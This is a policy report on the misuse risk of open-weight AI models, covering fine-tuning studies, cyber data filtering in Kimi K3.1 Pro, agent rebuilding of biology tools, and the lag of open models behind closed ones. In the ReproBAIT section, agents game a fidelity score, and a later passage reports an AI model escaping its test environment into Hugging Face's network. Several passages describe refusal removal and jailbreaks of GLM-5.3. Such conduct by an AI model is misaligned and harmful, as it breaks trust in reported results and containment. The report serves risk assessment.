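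Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate Inkling's worst-case capabilities. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with suppressed refusals, but the company has published no scores for them and, unlike OpenAI, has not described any training to make the model better at dangerous tasks. The study therefore addresses what Inkling would do if it stopped refusing, and provides less evidence about what capabilities a well-funded holder of the weights could add.

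The company concluded from this that the release was unlikely to add material risk to what existing open models already posed. The general scores on the model card make that plausible, because criminals could already get models that scored higher on coding tests. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, Inkling scored 77.6 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.6.

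The card is less informative about audio, where Inkling might be more unusual. It lists three audio tests but gives no other open model's scores on them, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the release added anything new in audio.

Inkling also scored 78.0 per cent on a test of responses to adversarial harmful prompts, slightly ahead of the next-best open model on the card. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0 per cent. The result matters mainly to companies that build on Inkling without modifying it.

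### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot went beyond comparing a finished model with others and tried to reduce the cyber capability of the model itself. On 24 October 2026, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

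Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data, used between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed such material from both stages. Maier does not mention any filtering of the original pretraining data, so K3.1 Pro probably kept much of the security knowledge it gained there.

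Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The table combines the figures in Maier's account with two from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

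| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19.0 per cent. But the released model still kept most of the improvement over K3:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.83

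How much the data removal achieved depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model on this test, so by this measure its release did not raise the best available open performance. Without the data removal, it would have scored almost five points above DeepSeek's model. But the model Moonshot published can still exploit four out of five of the flaws it was tested on, while its previous model could exploit one in three.

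Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This only partly defends the release, because a closed model's developer can watch for hacking and block users. OpenAI dealt with this problem by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, and also tested the open models that people could already download.

Moonshot AI had promised the weights by 4 November and released them on time or within hours of the deadline. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face was live that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights' release early on 5 November.

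Moonshot has not reported whether fine-tuning on security material restores the missing 9.5 points, and no outside group appears to have published such a test in the month since. Full recovery might be fairly easy, because the filter removed only a small part of the ability and left the programming skills that the rest depends on. But the model has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, so most people would have to wait for someone else to share a retrained copy.

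### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Moonshot's filter had a limited effect even though the company could see where the ability was coming from. Part of the reason may be that hacking mostly uses other skills. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to understand how the program behaves when something unexpected happens. A model that can read a large program, form a theory about a fault, test the theory and try again has learned much of what it needs for either job.

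In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the biology scores rose partly because the model learned to make better use of a web browser, which suggests that missing information had been holding it back. On the hacking challenges, the trained model made no attempt to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Its usual mistakes were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Developers work hard to remove those faults from every coding model, so making a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, whether or not they want that.

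A model can also practise writing exploits, because a computer immediately shows whether an exploit works and a holder can use that result as a reward in further training. In most of biology, somebody has to run an experiment to get a result. A model trained without examples of exploits can therefore still look for new ones by trial and error, whereas the holder may have to find any facts about a pathogen that the developer left out.

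The separation is a matter of degree, because biology also involves skills, such as planning experiments and working out why they failed, and hacking also involves some specialist facts, including how to get around particular protections. Removing examples of those facts might explain the 9.5 points. Thinking Machines is therefore hopeful about data curation only for dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge.

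### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer can withhold weights and still transfer an ability if other people can rebuild the model. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested this with specialist biology tools. The researchers gave four coding agents (AI models that write and run programs on their own) 12 hours on one graphics chip to build and train a tool already described in a published paper. The agents had the training data and either the paper's abstract or the full paper, but no internet access. Two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, were open-weight models.

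The researchers chose three tools. The simplest, which they call CMD to protect its owner's commercial interests, designs drug-like molecules, and its developers have released neither the code nor the weights. ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein and proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates new protein structures. They scored each copy by

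fidelity = 100 × score of the rebuilt tool / score of the original

on one chosen measure. The table shows the average over three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | CMD | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

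The agents did well on the two simpler tools, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt on CMD and $19 on ProteinMPNN. On ProteinMPNN, agents given the full paper scored an average of only 7.7 points higher than those given the abstract, so withholding the details would have made little difference for that tool.

None of the agents clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score came from a program that looked up known proteins instead of designing new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts produced almost only simple spirals, which may be easier to get right on this test. But the time limit may have been too strict, because the original developers' training code scored zero under the same conditions.

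These scores overstate how completely the agents copied the tools. The CMD score measured only the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, not whether they would work as drugs. An agent could also beat the original tool on one measure by concentrating on it, as Claude Opus 5 did with ProteinMPNN. Memory may also have helped the agents. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and an automated check found possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with 3 of 24 for CMD.

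If an agent can rebuild a small tool for $20, withholding the tool's weights protects very little and publishing them adds little risk. Controlling the training data may then work better, because the agents received it ready-made. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more work on this, as Maiwald and colleagues did after their study of protein models. None of this yet applies to the largest language models, which cost far more to train.

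Tests of a general-purpose model should also cover whether it can help people build specialist models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools and so get around the safeguards on existing ones. Kimi K3 averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN, and anyone with its weights and enough hardware can use it privately. Publishing such a model may therefore also give others the ability to build specialist models that other developers chose not to release.

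### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release changes the baseline for the next. Let H₀ be the expected harm before any release and Δₙ the marginal risk of release number n. After N releases, the harm is

H_N = H₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N

The risk each release adds, Δ, can be small while the total becomes large. For example, if each release added 2 per cent to the existing risk, 35 releases would double it, and every developer could truthfully report that its model had made little difference.

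Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any single large step. A strict rule that no release may exceed the best existing open model would prevent this in principle, but tests are not precise enough to enforce it. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some of their tests, so a slightly stronger model can easily pass as an equal one. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

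Comparing an open model with closed ones, as Moonshot did, sets no upper limit on how dangerous a released model can be, because a developer could wait some months, publish an ability that closed models already had, and still be behind them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

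A released model can also help produce later ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is also among the open models on Inkling's card. It therefore helped make Inkling both more capable and less exceptional in appearance. Testing Kimi K2.5 by itself would have missed both effects.

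There are good replies to the objection. A developer controls only its own release, and if people can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one prevents very little and gives up the benefits of openness. Defences also change over time, so harm need not rise whenever capability does. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that are rarely reviewed, and that capability should spread gradually. This argument depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and a fix helps only the people who install it.

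The most convincing reply is to keep the marginal comparison but add a fixed limit. OpenAI's study came close to this by using both the existing open models and its "High" threshold. The comparison shows what one release would change, while the limit prevents a long series of small changes from justifying anything. The limit works best before anyone crosses it. Once one developer publishes a model above it, others who respect it lose users and prevent little harm, so it probably needs an agreement among developers or a government to enforce it. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework can show where such coordination is needed but cannot create it.

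### Tests by the developers themselves

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot each wanted to publish the model they were assessing. Each chose the tests, the comparison models, how hard to try to bring out dangerous abilities, and what counted as an acceptable result. A developer that puts little effort into training its model to show these abilities will get a reassuringly low score, and readers cannot tell whether that score reflects a real limit of the model unless they know what the developer tried.

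The three companies provided different amounts of evidence. Wallace and colleagues described their method, results and weaknesses in some detail, and worked with SecureBio on some of the tests. Thinking Machines involved four outside organisations but summarised their findings itself. Moonshot published an unusual comparison with and without the filtered data, but ran it on its own private test.

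According to TechInformed, government institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. The model failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, while the strongest comparison models completed 20 on average. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But they could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

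Publishing the weights removes that obstacle, since any outside team with enough computing power can then repeat a developer's tests and try to beat its worst-case estimate. Such a team could now find out how much training K3.1 Pro needs to regain the hacking ability that Moonshot removed. If it needs very little, Moonshot can take that into account for its next model.

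## What has been observed after models were released

OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their models on the assumption that people with the weights would remove the refusals, and many do. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hosting site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. There is much less evidence about what people did with these models.

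### Altered models on a public site

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed an altered model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker wrote in November, the same uploader still had several other altered models on the site, including one that people could download only after accepting conditions. Other uploaders also offered models for attacks, and one claimed that tests had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

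The policy is difficult to apply because removing a model's refusals does not prove that the model was designed for attacks. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". A rule about purpose also depends on uploaders' descriptions of their models, which they can easily tone down.

The count does show that removing safeguards is common. Because uploaders share the results, other people need little skill to get an altered model. Sharing can also be quick. In November, one uploader was advertising an altered version of a model only a week after the original weights became public. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees distributing the result to everyone as different.

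The figure of 6,500 is rough. Stokel-Walker gives no source for it. Uploaders choose their own tags, so some of the models may refuse more than the tags suggest or may work badly. One uploader claims a refusal rate of 7.5 per cent from their own tests. The same altered model can appear several times in different compressed formats, and the count misses altered models without the tags.

A count of files doesn't show how many people run them, or why. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports the tool developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. The developer has an obvious interest in making that claim, but the number of uploads doesn't disprove it.

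### Misuse of open and served models

Fake sexual images are the harm most clearly linked to open weights. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024. In June 2026 Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker was writing for, reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior US political figures. Because these tools target particular people, they are evidence of their makers' intent as well as of what the models can do. A month later, Moon (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that researchers had found that most of the site's models would generate such images without the person's consent. This presumably refers to the image models they examined, since many models on the site produce only text.

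There is less evidence that attackers have used open models for hacking. An early example appears in *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 review of open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It mentions that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employee login credentials.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, is a more recent case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) warned that the model could build complete exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in a test on known browser flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. But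 Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month.

By the end of October, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of reports of critical software flaws, which people had begun to call Black October, and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He still thought that the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working". People often report a flaw so that others can repair it, and they need not disclose whether an AI model found it, or which model. October's events could therefore reflect more AI-assisted attacks, more AI-assisted repair, or both.

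Some of the best-known incidents did not depend on open weights. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, begins with a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and that AI had conducted almost entirely. The attackers used Claude, a served model. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network, but this was a failed test and not misuse by a holder. In August suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against government organisations in another Asian country, but Booz Allen does not say which model they used. Even CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the revelation in September that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

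Served models may dominate the record of misuse partly because their developers can detect and report it. Suppose criminals misuse served models 100 times and the providers catch 20 cases, while criminals misuse open models 500 times and investigators trace five. The public would hear of four times as many cases involving served models, even though criminals had misused open models five times as often. NTIA noted in 2024 that changes to a model are hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result. The shortage of attacks attributed to open models is therefore weak evidence that these models do little harm, though it is not evidence of hidden harm either.

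### How much released models refuse before anyone alters them

If a published model rarely refuses in the first place, a holder has little to remove. SecureBio, which helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, measures refusals in biology with a benchmark called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

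- the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict
- potentially risky research that verified researchers should be able to discuss
- harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone

One score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses. The other is the share of third-tier prompts that it answers, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything.

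SecureBio now repeats the test regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores changed little between early October and early November 2026, and the large changes it describes involved models run as hosted services. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused about 99 per cent of the dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless and borderline prompts it answered rose from 37.3 to 56.7 per cent. In both cases, the service had changed how often it blocked requests before the model could answer.

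The same thing had happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro in earlier tests. Its refusal score rose from 46 to 74 per cent, and almost all of its refusals changed from written answers to blocks by the service, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. If Google published the weights, the filter would not come with them, so 46 per cent is a better guide to how a holder's copy would score. For the same reason, an open model might refuse more often on a company's website than on a holder's own computer.

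The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards hardly affected its hacking tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the researchers only had to retry a few times.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, without changing the weights. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after they removed its safety restrictions. For some kinds of request, then, removing the safeguards could add almost nothing to what the simple techniques already achieve.

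Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase malicious people's ability to hack. This is plausible for people who use the model without modifying it. For a determined person who has the weights, stronger refusals would mainly have added a step before the same result. The attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards, but Anthropic serves those models itself, so the comparison does not show how well Claude's refusals would survive if Anthropic published the weights.

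### How soon open models catch up

The lag between open and closed models determines how long developers can keep control of a new ability before people can download something similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published the most recent general measurement on 3 December. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale, and calculated

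lag at release = day the weights became public − first day a public closed model scored at least as high

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so open models were by then 93 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. By this measure, the best open releases are about as close to the frontier as they were two years ago. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

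For hacking, AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to some that normally take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second used simulated networks with no active defenders. An attack on one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards this comparison as weaker evidence than the first because it used fewer tests.

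Open models were also cheaper to run in AISI's tests. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

In December AISI repeated the exercise on three new networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Moonshot published its weights. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed broadly the same, while the models people can download have become better at hacking.

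Two other organisations have made similar comparisons. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looks for the earlier closed model that an open one most resembles. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers Epoch AI's separate index for hacking.

| Open model | Ability | Source and date in 2026 | Lag |
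|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since January | General | Epoch AI, May | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI, July | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI, July | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | AISI, July | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Raschka, December | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | AISI, December | About 5 months |

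These figures do not all measure the same interval. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October result as a comparison with closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month by then, so its lag at release was probably shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed further in hacking than in general ability. This might be partly because Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training, but the two measurements also used different tests and different closed models.

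A delay of a few months still has some value if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about five months before Anthropic judged that an open model was comparably good at building exploits.

### How official bodies describe the risk

In a 2024 review, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that people with a model's weights can strip out its safety features, that methods for protecting hosted models do not reliably work on open ones, and that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It cited an experiment that removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. NTIA thought that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might work, but said that researchers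 had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked. Later experiments on unlearning, which aims to remove such information from a model, have given little reason for more confidence.

NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of hacking unclear and noted that open weights let companies build security tools without sending sensitive data to an outside provider.

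By 2026, official assessments of what open models can do had changed much more than official views of their safeguards. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, though still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. It later found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) says that CAISI and AISI now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. As the title implies, the paper predicts such an attack rather than describing one that had happened.

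AISI largely discounts refusals as protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. It treats the lag before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards as time for defenders to prepare, and repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. AISI thinks developers could still reduce the risk meaningfully by combining several methods, including changes to training, safeguards, audits and controls on access, though none guarantees safety.

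Governments can also intervene more easily when a developer serves a model than when it releases the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. An order to the developer could not have disabled copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.
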